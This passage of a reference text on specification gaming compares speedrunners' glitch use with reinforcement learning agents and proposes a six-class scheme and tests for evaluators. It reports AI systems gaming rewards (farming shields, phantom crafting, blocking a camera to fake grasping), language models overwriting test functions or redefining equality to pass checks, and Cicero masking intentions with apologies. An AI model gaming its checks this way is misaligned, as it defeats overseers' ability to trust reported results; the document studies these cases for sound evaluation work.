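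An earlier study by Bainbridge and Bainbridge, published in 2007, classified 751 glitches in 155 games and suggested causes for 580 of them. It put all ordinary programming mistakes under "bad code", which Forward and colleagues divide into specific weaknesses. Both studies include two kinds of glitch: objects whose boundaries don't match what the player sees, and odd results when a player does something nobody expected. This suggests that at least those kinds are common outside Mario games.

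### How communities respond

When someone finds a new exploit, a speedrunning community can ban it, accept it or give it its own category, and Super Mario Bros. players have done all three.

Neither the speedrunning community nor TASVideos accepts a completion that begins with swapping cartridges while the console is on, according to -7. After a reset, the program can let a player continue from the world where the last game ended, and it checks a few values in memory to detect a reset. Swapping cartridges lets a player set those values and begin in world 8, skipping half of the required levels. The ban protects the starting conditions, much as an evaluator would reject a result from an agent that began an episode halfway through.

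Runs that end through the Minus World got their own category. Speed Demos Archive's history shows the record falling from 2:35.99 in October 2013 to 2:33.248 in February 2018. That is about half the time of a normal run, so on a shared leaderboard these runs would have outranked every other route. Kotaku expects the 2026 exploit to get its own category too if anyone makes it fast enough to matter. When the exploit was published on TASVideos, one commenter admired the work but objected that the run was neither the fastest nor the first to execute arbitrary code in the game. One of the run's authors replied that the earlier case had needed a cartridge swap, which is normally banned.

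The flagpole glitch is an example of the third response. People improving tool-assisted runs discovered the trick, which requires specific inputs on specific frames, and human record-holders adopted it. In Motherboard's *the 33 year quest for the perfect run of super mario bros*, the former record-holder Darbian says the game is now about how many tool-assisted techniques a person can fit into one playthrough. The community could have kept the glitch out of its main category but preferred to make the game harder to master.

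### How studios respond

Studios have different reasons to act, since most of their customers will never attempt a record. Nintendo removed the Minus World from later releases of Super Mario Bros., according to HotHardware's *Amazing Super Mario Bros 2 Minus World Lost Levels Found*, although the disk version still has one. Nintendo also tried to keep such levels out of the Japanese sequel, but almost forty years later players found another way to reach them. The remake in Super Mario All-Stars also limits the player to 128 lives and makes an invisible plant visible, according to Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches*.

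Designers sometimes like a glitch enough to keep it. Mario can run across small gaps without falling. In August 2026, GamesRadar+'s *One of Mario's iconic abilities was actually just a glitch* reported that Shigeru Miyamoto, who led the game's design, said this began as a bug in how the program detected the ground. He said he told the team to "leave it as is" because it was fun. Forty years later, Mario can still do it in Super Mario Bros. Wonder. So a behaviour can begin as a mistake and later become intended, and the code alone would not show when that happened.

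Studios have also consulted speedrunners during development. In the SpeedrunBench paper, Fujinuma and colleagues cite earlier work in which several studios said studying speedruns had shaped their design decisions. They don't name the studios or say what changed, so this is weaker evidence than the other two cases. Studios have a clear reason to consult runners, though, because someone who has spent years looking for gaps will find some that ordinary testers would miss.

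### Where runners and trained agents differ

A speedrunner and a reinforcement learning agent both pursue whatever the scoring rule measures, and both play the game far more times than its makers expected. If an agent rewarded for a low race time happened to take the cannon route past Koopa the Quick, training would reinforce that choice. Speedrunners' exploits therefore show that game programs have gaps and what kind of programming leaves them open.

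Speedrunning exploits are poorer evidence about what an agent will do, because runners, unlike agents, know what the designers intended. Runners can tell that a zero-second race isn't a race, and they need that knowledge to run a glitchless leaderboard.

Runners also share what they find, which an agent in training does not do. The team behind the 2026 exploit published its method, its chat logs and a video. Runners choose their own rules too, so they can vote to ban a trick that ruins a category.

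People and agents also search for glitches differently. Forward and colleagues say that people who hunt for glitches mostly take programs apart or try to recreate isolated reports. An agent that sees only the screen would be very unlikely to find the six steps of the 2026 exploit by trial and error, because the first five earn nothing. A language model that can read the program's code is much closer to threecreepio's position. Other glitches mainly take many attempts. In The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker, runners suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier. Someone eventually did it by accident, and it took more years to do it again. An agent playing thousands of copies of the game at once would have a large advantage in finding and repeating such a glitch.

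Some runners already combine the two approaches. Groß and colleagues describe a player called JaV, who used a genetic algorithm to choose the order of checkpoints in the racing game TrackMania Nations Forever. Such an algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines its best solutions. JaV removed implausible connections by hand before the search and test-drove the results afterwards, because some routes that scored well in the search made no sense on the track. The remaining routes led to faster leaderboard times.

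## Classifying the ways a score departs from intent

An environment builder who finds an exploit needs to know which part of the rule to change. A fence across the lagoon would have stopped the CoastRunners agent, but a barrier would not fix the race timer in Super Mario 64, which starts only when Mario lands. Researchers have sorted exploits in several ways, mostly for other kinds of task. This reference combines those schemes into the six classes below and adapts them to games. The tests run in the order shown, and the first one answered yes determines the class.

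| Order | Class | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interference with the scorer | The agent changes the recorded result, or whatever computes it | Recompute the score from a recording, using a copy of the scorer that the agent could not reach. Do the totals differ? |
| 2 | False detection | The program gives points for an event that did not happen | Have a person check the rewarded events against the recording. Are any of them missing? |
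| 3 | Missing constraint | The agent uses a move or a place that the makers never meant to allow | Show the makers the moves without the score. Would they say the game should have prevented them? |
| 4 | Ending and clock effects | The agent gains by changing when play stops or restarts, or how time counts | Compare strategies over the same amount of active play, with no restarts. Does the advantage disappear? |
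| 5 | Repeated reward | An event goes on earning points after it has stopped being progress | Count each event once. Does the advantage disappear? |
| 6 | Partial credit that outweighs the goal | Smaller rewards add up to more than the goal is worth | Raise the value of the goal. Does reaching it become the better strategy? |

The order matters because each test depends on the earlier answers. It makes no sense to compare the points awarded for two events if one of them never happened, or to ask whether an event happened if the agent wrote the total score itself.

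Most of the tests need no new training. An evaluator can rescore recordings of the suspect strategy and of ordinary play under the changed rule and see which scores higher. The tests assume that someone has already judged that the strategy departs from intent. A tennis player who wins forty points with the same serve, for example, earns a repeated reward without departing from the game's intent.

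### Repeated reward and partial credit

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each soldier. Dharna and colleagues recount that the challenge's designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' hit points or shields. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, grow back. The agents learned to keep Protoss enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover, and damage the shields again.

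Suppose a Protoss unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns 1 point. (These numbers are invented and leave out any bonus for winning.) Killing the unit outright earns 150 points and leaves nothing more to hit. Stripping the shield and backing off while it regenerates earns 50 points each time, so four rounds earn 200 and the unit is still alive. If each shield point counted only once, the four rounds would earn 50 points and killing the unit would be the better choice. Players who kept going back through the doorway in P.O.W. were collecting repeatable points in the same way.

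Rewards for exploration can repeat too. A developer named Whidden trained an agent on Pokémon Red and rewarded it for every screen that looked unlike the ones in a stored collection. With this reward, the agent left the first room but then stayed in the starting town, where moving flowers, moving water and passing characters kept producing new screens. After Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

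The rule required only a new screen, and the flowers did produce new screens. The detector therefore worked correctly, even though the same few flowers could trigger it forever. One could still call this false detection if Whidden wanted to reward reaching a new place.

One agent found an odder loop in Q\*bert, an arcade game about hopping around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network, plays a game with each version and blends the versions that score best. The agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to regain the lost life, and the agent then repeated the sequence.

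A DQN agent would have had no reason to learn this strategy, because its training episodes ended at the first death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes run through several lives so that agents could learn strategies like this one, which span more than one life.

Partial credit can also lead an agent to neglect the goal, but it has a ceiling. In the toy race, the finishing bonus had to grow with the time limit because the boat could keep earning points by circling. A chess player, by contrast, can capture at most fifteen pieces, so if each capture earns 1 point, a win worth 16 beats any number of captures, however long the game lasts. If a win were worth only 5, an agent could do well by playing like the beginner who takes every piece on offer and gets checkmated.

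A program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 played Tetris rather like that beginner. Placing a piece earns a few points, and the program dropped pieces as fast as it could without trying to pack them together. It never completed a row. The small reward for each piece probably explains this, although a program that looked further ahead might have found that packing earns more points. Agents in NetHack that stayed near the surface to kill monsters also took small, early rewards over larger, later ones.

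Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw a milder departure from intent in agents trained on unclipped scores. They concentrated on the most valuable events, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear to kill them as they arrived, but it could not tell when the invincibility had run out.

### False detection and interference with the scorer

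A footballer can win a penalty by diving, even when the referee is honest and the scoreboard is accurate, because the dive makes the referee think there was a foul when nobody committed one.

OpenAI's Minecraft agents, which first learned from videos of people playing, found an equivalent exploit when they were trained further on rewards for obtaining items. A player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment can make the item appear in the inventory without crafting it. This phantom item requires no materials and has no use. The game does not register it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

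Dharna and colleagues explain that this cut the agents off from everything that came later, because they could not make a wooden pickaxe at a phantom crafting table. The researchers thought this was the main reason that agents trained directly from their general model never learned even the preliminary steps to making one. Agents that started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human play did not get stuck this way, probably because they already had a strong habit of crafting things properly. Both kinds of agent trained under the same flawed rule, so a rule can be flawed even if a particular agent never exploits it.

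The detector can also be a person. In another experiment, people watched a robot claw through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to grasp it. (A NetHack agent managed something similar by hallucinating the character it was supposed to find.)

Tampering with the scoring process, as a player might by bribing the referee or changing the scoreboard, is different from exploiting the scoring rules. Amodei and colleagues point out that even the abstract score of a board game has to exist somewhere physical, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with the sensor that counts it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list the parts an agent might reach: the human feedback, the observations the scorer works from,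 the scoring code and the place in memory that holds the reward.

Recomputing the score distinguishes the two classes. A second copy of the Minecraft reward function, given the same recording, would count the phantom table again. If an agent had overwritten its total, a second copy of the scorer would compute a different total.

In games, the clearest cases of tampering come from people, such as the players who make Super Mario Bros. run their button presses as code. Leike and colleagues noted that an agent could in theory use the same kind of trick in Super Mario World to raise its own score, but they called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived". That description no longer fits tampering by language models that write code. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes models overwriting the functions meant to test their work, and a trick that redefines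 equality for a result so that it matches whatever answer the test expects.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a version of the first test in the table. The benchmark gives language models long tasks with real software tools, and its graders check for changes to protected files and independently recompute the results.

### Missing constraints

Sometimes the score is accurate and the agent has reached the goal, but the designers object to how it got there. For example, speedrunners use a rabbit to push Mario through a locked door.

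In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable blocks, walls and ramps. The first version had no outer edge. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and kept running, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They did stay hidden, and they won every time. The experimenters then enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it.

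After several more rounds of invention on both sides, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because agents could apply force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle sent it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

The StarCraft agents found a gap of this kind in experiments without shaping rewards. Rewards were rising, so the researchers assumed the agents were learning to fight. They then saw that the agents had learned to run outside the area where they had control, at which point StarCraft II's built-in AI took over the soldiers and fought competently. Without a reward for damage, an agent has no reason to farm shields, but it can still earn the reward for winning without fighting.

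The game may be a neural network that imitates another game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside an imitation of the shooter Doom, and it learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from ever launching a fireball. The real game does not have this weakness, so a high score in the imitation did not predict how well the agent would play Doom.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported a second strange result in Q\*bert. An agent finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not go on to the next round, but the platforms blinked and the agent gained close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers did not know why. The game's makers can hardly have planned this, so it belongs here for now, but tracing the cause in the program might show that it belongs in another category. For instance, if the game was repeatedly awarding the bonus for finishing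 a level, that would be false detection.

### Endings, clocks and a case that fits two classes

When the stack had reached the top and the next piece was about to end the game, Murphy's Tetris program paused the game and left it paused. The program had analysed a recording of a person playing, picked out values in the game's memory that tended to rise, and searched for button presses that would raise those values, not just the score. Losing would presumably have wiped out those gains, and pausing kept them.

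The same program also paused Bubble Bobble when it was in trouble, once for about a thousand frames. It resumed as soon as its search found a way out, and then killed three monsters. A rule against pausing would therefore prevent this useful tactic as well as the evasion in Tetris. Leaving paused time out of the comparison would address only the Tetris case, because a player who can avoid losing only by never resuming has lost. Football teams also run down the clock by keeping the ball in a corner until the final whistle, but they do it to protect a lead.

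An exploit in the Atari game Road Runner fits two classes. The player runs from the Coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the exploit, which earlier researchers had reported. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1, which makes it replay part of the level. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

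This could be an ending effect, because dying would have gained nothing if the game had put the player back at the point of death. It could also be repeated reward, because the replay would have been worthless if each birdseed counted only once per game. Since both categories fit, the order in the table is used to classify it as an ending effect.

The choice matters because the repairs affect different players. If seeds count only once, an honest player who dies by accident has to replay the level for no points. Moving the restart point changes the game for everyone and may make it easier.

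An evaluator should therefore record every class that tests positive and use the order only to choose the main one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* likewise allows a single run to fall under several of its six categories and uses a fixed rule of precedence to pick the primary one.

A repair can also move an exploit into another class. Saunders and colleagues trained a second network to recognise when the agent was about to die on Level 1 and to block the action. This worked until, after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote. The blocking network failed to recognise this death, presumably because it had seen few in that position. The agent was still dying to get the restart, but it now needed a detection error to do so.

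The Road Runner trick and the phantom crafting table both earn less than the best strategy under their own rules. An agent that mastered Level 2 would presumably earn more by staying alive. Dharna and colleagues say that a Minecraft agent that has learned to make advanced items will give up phantom crafting, because it brings a quick reward but a much lower total. With shield farming, by contrast, a better agent would only farm more efficiently. Krakovna and colleagues' warning that stronger algorithms make exploits worse therefore applies to shield farming, but greater skill might end the other two exploits. An evaluator can tell the two kinds apart by calculating from the scoring rule whether excellent ordinary play would earn more than the exploit.

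### What other classifications separate

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between faulty rewards and faulty environments "necessarily fuzzy". They class the hiders' escape with the wall as an environment problem because the researchers changed both the reward and the environment to stop it. They also class the StarCraft agents' escape from the zone of control as an environment problem because the designers changed the boundary. If the designers had instead penalised the agents for letting the built-in AI take over, Dharna and colleagues would have called it a reward problem.

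This division is useful for recounting the history of a case, but it is little help to a builder who is still choosing a fix. It does distinguish a bug in the simulator from a badly chosen point value, which some other schemes group together.

Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function values, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Preventing gaming requires a more accurate reward, while preventing tampering requires more secure software and hardware. But gaming covers nearly every exploit a game-playing agent is likely to use, from farming shields to chasing partial credit. Box surfing fits neither term well, because the reward for finding the hiders was correct and the agents didn't interfere with how it was computed.

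Amodei and colleagues ask why such gaps exist at all, and give six causes:

- **Partially observed goals:** the reward depends on an incomplete view of the world.
- **Complicated systems:** more code means more bugs.
- **Abstract rewards:** a learned model of a concept can be wrong in places.
- **Goodhart's law:** a measure stops tracking the goal once somebody optimises it hard.
- **Feedback loops:** a measure amplifies itself, as when popular advertisements get larger type and so become more popular.
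- **Environmental embedding:** the reward has to exist somewhere, and the agent may be able to reach it.

These causes separate cases that the six classes group together. The claw exploited a partial view, the phantom crafting table depended on a bug, and a judge that is itself a neural network could fail because it had learned the wrong concept. All three are false detection, but the first needs another camera, the second needs a correction to the code, and the third needs more training data. Goodhart's law, however, covers both repeated reward and partial credit, which the classes separate, and none of the causes covers endings or clocks.

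The next table classifies five cases under all four schemes. Dharna and colleagues classified the shields, the claw and the boxes, and Amodei and colleagues give the altered sensor as an example of embedding. The other classifications are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Six classes | Reward or environment? | Gaming or tampering? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming StarCraft shields | Repeated reward | Reward | Gaming | Goodhart's law |
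| Claw in front of the camera | False detection | Reward | Either | Partially observed goals |
| Surfing on boxes | Missing constraint | Environment | Neither fits well | Complicated systems |
| Dying in Road Runner | Ending and clock effects | Reward | Gaming | Goodhart's law |
| Altering the sensor that counts the score | Interference with the scorer | Environment | Tampering | Environmental embedding |

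The claw is the hardest to classify. Leike and colleagues count interference with the scorer's observations as tampering, and blocking a camera's view could qualify. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they act and lists camera-angle tricks at the environment level, alongside rewriting tests. The claw stays under false detection in the six classes because the camera, the judge and the record all worked normally.

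Some schemes are hard to apply because their categories overlap so much. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories. It defines one of them, specification gaming, as satisfying the literal reward while violating the intent, which would cover most of the other five. It also separates reward tampering from wireheading, although Amodei and colleagues use "wireheading" for an agent's tampering with its own reward.

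*Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a distinction that all of these miss, between exploiting the reward an agent trained on and cheating at a task that somebody has just described to it, which the essay calls task gaming. The CoastRunners agent exploited its training reward. A language model that is told to get a fast time in a game, and cheats to do so, is task gaming, and it may never have trained on that game's score.

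The essay argues that task gaming can arise even when the training reward was accurate. It speculates, for example, that a model trained to be persistent may carry the habit too far. The six classes identify the gap an agent used, however the agent came to know the rule, but they do not explain why it was inclined to use that gap. Closing the gap may therefore leave the inclination in place.

### Why anecdotes do not give frequencies

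Builders could look for the most common class first if they knew which it was, but published collections can't show this. *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduces a master list that draws on earlier lists and readers' submissions, and includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack. An example reaches the list only if somebody noticed it, understood it and thought it worth submitting. Surfing on a box easily qualifies, but an agent that slightly neglects the goal because a side task earns slightly too many points probably just looks mediocre, so nobody submits it.

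Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts from the researchers involved. Their sections on reward hacking and foundation models contain nine exploits in games, counting hide-and-seek once. Three involve repeated reward, three missing constraints, two false detection, and one, the camping in NetHack, partial credit. The nine are not a representative sample, because none is an ending effect, and Road Runner and Tetris show that endings can also be exploited.

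*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, advises against combining different mechanisms into one exploit rate. It says researchers who report a rate should state the unit of analysis, whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs they did, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

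The survey cites exploit rates of 0.6 percent for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one family of models on one set of tasks, and the survey calls it only suggestive evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

How common an exploit appears can vary several-fold with the unit counted. In Q\*bert, Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the agent that had found the blinking platforms 30 times, from slightly different starts, and 22 of those runs scored low, so the bug appeared in 8 of 30 runs (27 percent). Their main results cover three separately trained Q\*bert agents with 30 runs each, and only one agent has scores that high, so the bug appeared in 8 of 90 runs (9 percent), or in one agent of three. The paper covers eight games and reports such a bug in one, or 12.5 percent. The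 agent's average score of about 263,000 isn't typical of any run, because each run either scored close to a million or missed the bug and scored far less.

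## Deciding whether a strategy is an exploit

The Q\*bert agent that made the platforms blink surprised the researchers who trained it, and they attributed its score to a bug. Experts have admired other strategies that surprised them just as much.

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

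Something similar happened in poker. A program called Libratus, which beat top players in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of only 100 or 200 dollars. Strong players had avoided such bets for years because they associated them with bad players. Many now use them in high-stakes games.

Experts don't always adopt a legal strategy that works. Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, played Germany as a naval power and left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says this was extremely effective and that he would probably improve his average by copying it. He still won't play the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might have done well in.

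A strategy can look like a blunder, break with tradition and displease experts without being an exploit. Move 37 is an easy case because AlphaGo was playing for the same kind of win that its makers and opponent had in mind, and placing a stone on the fifth line is legal. Judging a strategy is harder when it wins under the rule as written but someone objects that the rule was never supposed to reward it.

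### Code, intent, convention or purpose

One way to decide is by what the program's code allows. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, treats the code as a game's explicit rules. A speedrun never breaks these, because if Mario can get through a wall, the code allows it. A speedrun does break implicit rules, which players assume exist because of the game's world or because other games have them.

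Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, reaches nearly the same verdict with a different argument, treating code as a game's physics rather than its rules. When Dick Fosbury went over the high-jump bar in a new way, he broke no rule but made better use of physics, and a speedrunner who slips through a wall does the same. Speedrunners aren't bound by the makers' wishes because they are playing their own game inside somebody else's software. They set its rules, which ban altered hardware, altered code, faked recordings and cheat codes.

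Cheat codes are a problem for the view that anything a game's code allows is legitimate, since the makers put them in the program. In Grand Theft Auto IV, a player can restore health by dialling a secret number on the character's phone, and speedrunning leaderboards ban this in every category. Yet runners of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time may use a glitch that makes the hero practically invincible. Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners value subverting the makers' intentions above everything else, including skill, and a cheat code does exactly what its makers intended. This explanation fits the bans, but it means that the makers' intent still matters, because a shortcut is legitimate only if they didn't intend it.

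A more obvious test, whether the makers intended the strategy, is hard to apply to glitchless speedruns, as Ricksand shows in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*. In Ocarina of Time, explosions push the hero, Link, away. Runners jump off a ledge holding a bomb so that the blast carries him to places he shouldn't reach yet. They also let him die on purpose when the place where he comes back to life is nearer to the next objective. The makers meant explosions to push Link and death to move him, but presumably not as ways to travel. Ricksand calls an intended mechanic with an unintended result an "exploit" and an unintended mechanic a "glitch". This sense of "exploit" is narrower than the usual one in AI research.

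If runners had to play as the makers imagined, they could do neither. Ricksand therefore sets aside the ideal playthrough and allows a technique in a glitchless run if and only if it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's world. Bombs push people in that world, so the bomb jump is allowed. Most stories give no sign that the hero is invincible, so a cheat code for invincibility is not allowed. He concedes that the rule offers no guidance on abstract games, and that a fan could try to explain a glitch as magic.

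The players' conventions are a third possibility. They settle practical questions that neither code nor intent can, such as how much of a game a runner has to complete. Ricksand rejects them as a foundation because they only describe what people currently accept. A run could set a record one year and be invalid the next, and nobody could say which verdict was right. He would rather disqualify most current glitchless runs than accept that. The problem is smaller for an evaluator, who can report which version of the rules a result was achieved under.

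The remaining answer is that no strategy is an exploit in itself, because whether it counts as one depends on what someone is using the score to show. Krakovna and colleagues took this view when they said that a loophole can be good news for someone testing a learning algorithm and bad news for someone who wants the boat to race.

### Eurisko's fleet

These answers lead to different conclusions about an old case from a tabletop war game. In Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament form of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships. The rules for designing the ships run to more than a hundred pages. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University who had never played before, entered a tournament in July 1981 with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped to design.

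In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes giving the program 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko altered the designs, at first randomly, and simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each. After a battle it compared the two fleets, generated rules that would have favoured the winner, tested them against earlier battles and used the ones that held up to guide the next designs. About every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat threw out the rules he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited 60 percent of the result to himself and 40 percent to the program.

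Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100, and 75 of them were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small missile weapons. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the fleet lost 50 ships in its opening battle but destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. Most opponents surrendered within minutes. The fleet also had a tiny ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it, so the fleet could never be completely defeated. Eurisko found this trick when a lifeboat kept surviving in an otherwise hopeless fleet.

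The game's designers had run their own computer model and concluded from it that the best fleet was about twenty huge ships. Most entrants agreed, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction of the event, reports that the runner-up had a fleet similar to Eurisko's, with many small, armoured ships. It also lists three separate tournaments that year, with three winners and no play-off, so Lenat's claim that the win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States is somewhat overstated.

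*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of new rules, gives the organisers' view. Doug Housman, who ran tournament play, wrote that the year's winners were "the 'Rocks'", apparently ships with hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids, rather than the sleek wedge-shaped ships many had expected. His biggest complaint was that a one-ton turret could fire three missiles a turn indefinitely, although each missile was supposed to weigh 50 kilograms. Some games had gone past 400 turns, enough for a single turret to fire 60 tons of missiles. Housman proposed limiting each turret to 30 missiles, enough for ten turns. He also proposed that a roll of 12 always hit a fighter, so that no fighter would be impossible to hit.

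Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules for 1982 only a week or so before the tournament. He probably had some warning, though, since the surviving copy of Housman's draft dates from February and is in a directory labelled with the initials DBL. Lenat writes that the changes nullified most of his fleet's unusual features but made other combinations possible. Eurisko designed a new fleet, which *Note to Self* describes as fast and unarmoured, and won again. By Lenat's account, the organisers then asked him not to come back, and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

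### Four verdicts on one fleet

By the letter of the rules, the 1981 fleet was legal. But a rulebook can be silent, whereas a program always does something. According to Housman, the Traveller rules mentioned magazines for storing missiles and never explained how they worked. Somebody had to decide whether that meant unlimited missiles. Lenat later said that the other entrants filled such holes with realistic answers and that Eurisko didn't know enough about the world to do the same, in a passage quoted by Koster, in *How David Beats Goliath*. (The same passage has Eurisko sending a thousand defenceless ships into battle, which can't be the armoured fleet of 96 that won in 1981.)

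If we judge by the designers' intent, only some parts of the fleet were exploits. The rules allowed asteroid hulls and made players trade speed against armour, so buying many cheap, tough ships was a fair solution, even if the designers had expected a different one. In the draft, Housman doesn't ban asteroid hulls or reduce the number of ships, but does try to eliminate endless missiles and unhittable ships. Ricksand's rule would also exclude the missiles, because a one-ton turret couldn't fire 60 tons of them if missiles have weight. It might allow the unhittable ship, because a small, nimble ship that nobody can hit isn't absurd in a space story.

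Convention is a less useful test. In 1981 nobody had agreed to avoid such fleets, and at least one other player had built one. It is unclear whether the style was already common, because Housman says the rocks won tournaments that year, while *Note to Self* calls the other two winning fleets conventional. If the organisers did ask Lenat to stay away, they changed who could take part, which isn't evidence about whether the fleet was well designed.

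Lenat cited the wins as evidence that his program could make useful discoveries in more than one field. For that purpose, finding what he himself calls loopholes was the achievement. But it is unclear how much the program contributed. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the win may have had more to do with the game than with Eurisko. If the make-up of the fleets decides most battles, any program that simulates enough battles might find a winning fleet. The post proposes testing this with well-known methods. If they also produced winning fleets, Eurisko's ability to invent its own design rules would look much less important. The runner-up's fleet already suggests that this ability mattered less, at least for the basic design.

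Purpose is the most useful of the four for judging what a score proves. But someone who chooses the purpose after seeing the result can nearly always find one that the strategy serves, as Lenat's case also illustrates. So an evaluator should write down what the score is meant to show before looking at how the agent got it.

### What players object to

People who play games for fun seem to care less about these principles than about who gets hurt. For *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, Backus (2025) interviewed six experienced players for 30 to 60 minutes each and watched half an hour from each of two recorded livestreams. Backus concluded that the type of bug mattered less to players than its frequency, setting and outcome.

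The interviewees disliked players who used a bug to gain an advantage over others, and often called it cheating. They had no objection to speedrunners using the same kind of bug, because it didn't spoil anyone else's game. In one of the recordings, players of Call of Duty: Warzone deliberately put a gun turret on a truck, where it wasn't supposed to go. The truck started sinking into the ground and one of the team was killed, which the streamer and commenters found hilarious. But one interviewee said a bug was fun the first fifteen times and then got really annoying.

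They were divided about fixing bugs. Some thought a patch could make a game boring by removing a bug they liked, though they wanted serious bugs fixed. Most held the developers responsible for finding bugs, and some thought a good player should report them.

This very small study can't show how common these attitudes are. All six interviewees were graduate students in the same department, Backus found them through acquaintances, and both recordings came from one streamer whose community Backus belongs to. But the study does suggest one reason arguments about exploits keep repeating without being settled. Two people can agree about what the code does and what its makers wanted, and still disagree because one is thinking of a tournament and the other of an evening with friends.

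### Four questions for an evaluator

An evaluator doesn't have to settle the philosophy. Four narrower questions usually produce enough evidence for a decision:

| Question | Move 37 | Eurisko's 1981 fleet | Circling in CoastRunners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the maker change the game on seeing it? | No sign of it, and players adopted the idea | Yes, for the missiles and unhittable ships | Unknown |
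| Does the skill survive a patch? | There is nothing to patch | Most of the design did not, but the method won again | Circling would not survive a fence across the lagoon |
| Does it serve the purpose the score was cited for? | Yes, winning at Go | Yes for automated discovery, with a large human share | No, the score was supposed to measure racing |
| Did somebody disclose it? | Yes, the moves were public | Yes, Lenat published an account | Yes, OpenAI published an account |

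A maker's reaction is good evidence of whether a strategy is an exploit, but it doesn't settle the question, because makers have other interests. Backus describes earlier research by Jaroslav Švelch on a studio that sold in-game advantages for real money. The studio patched a bug that let players avoid paying. When another bug helped players collect materials a little faster but didn't directly replace a purchase, the studio declared it a feature. Atari was also thinking about money when it dealt with lurking in Asteroids. An evaluator should therefore ask why the maker would change the game. The maker's reason counts against the strategy if it is that the strategy avoids the challenge, but not if it is only that the strategy reduces sales.

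The question about patches needs two tests, one of the trained agent and one of its learning method, because closing a gap can defeat a strategy without showing that the agent learned nothing else. In an invented example, an agent scores 1,000 points in a game where ordinary good play earns 600. After a patch, the same agent scores 150. When it is retrained from scratch on the patched game, with the same method and amount of practice, it scores 620. The first score depended almost entirely on the gap, but the learning method is sound. Eurisko's record looks like this, although Lenat helped both times.

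Another program for Diplomacy shows why the purpose has to be specific. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language and are free to lie. Its makers trained it to send messages that matched its plans. When it was about to do something another player would resent, it often went quiet, because a filter threw out honest messages that would have hurt its position. On the next turn it sometimes apologised for not seeing the other player's message in time. Zijlstra, who helped to develop Cicero, says players often accepted this and went on working with it. The trick is legitimate if the results are used as evidence that Cicero plays Diplomacy well, but it would be an exploit if somebody cited them to show that a program can win by honest negotiation.

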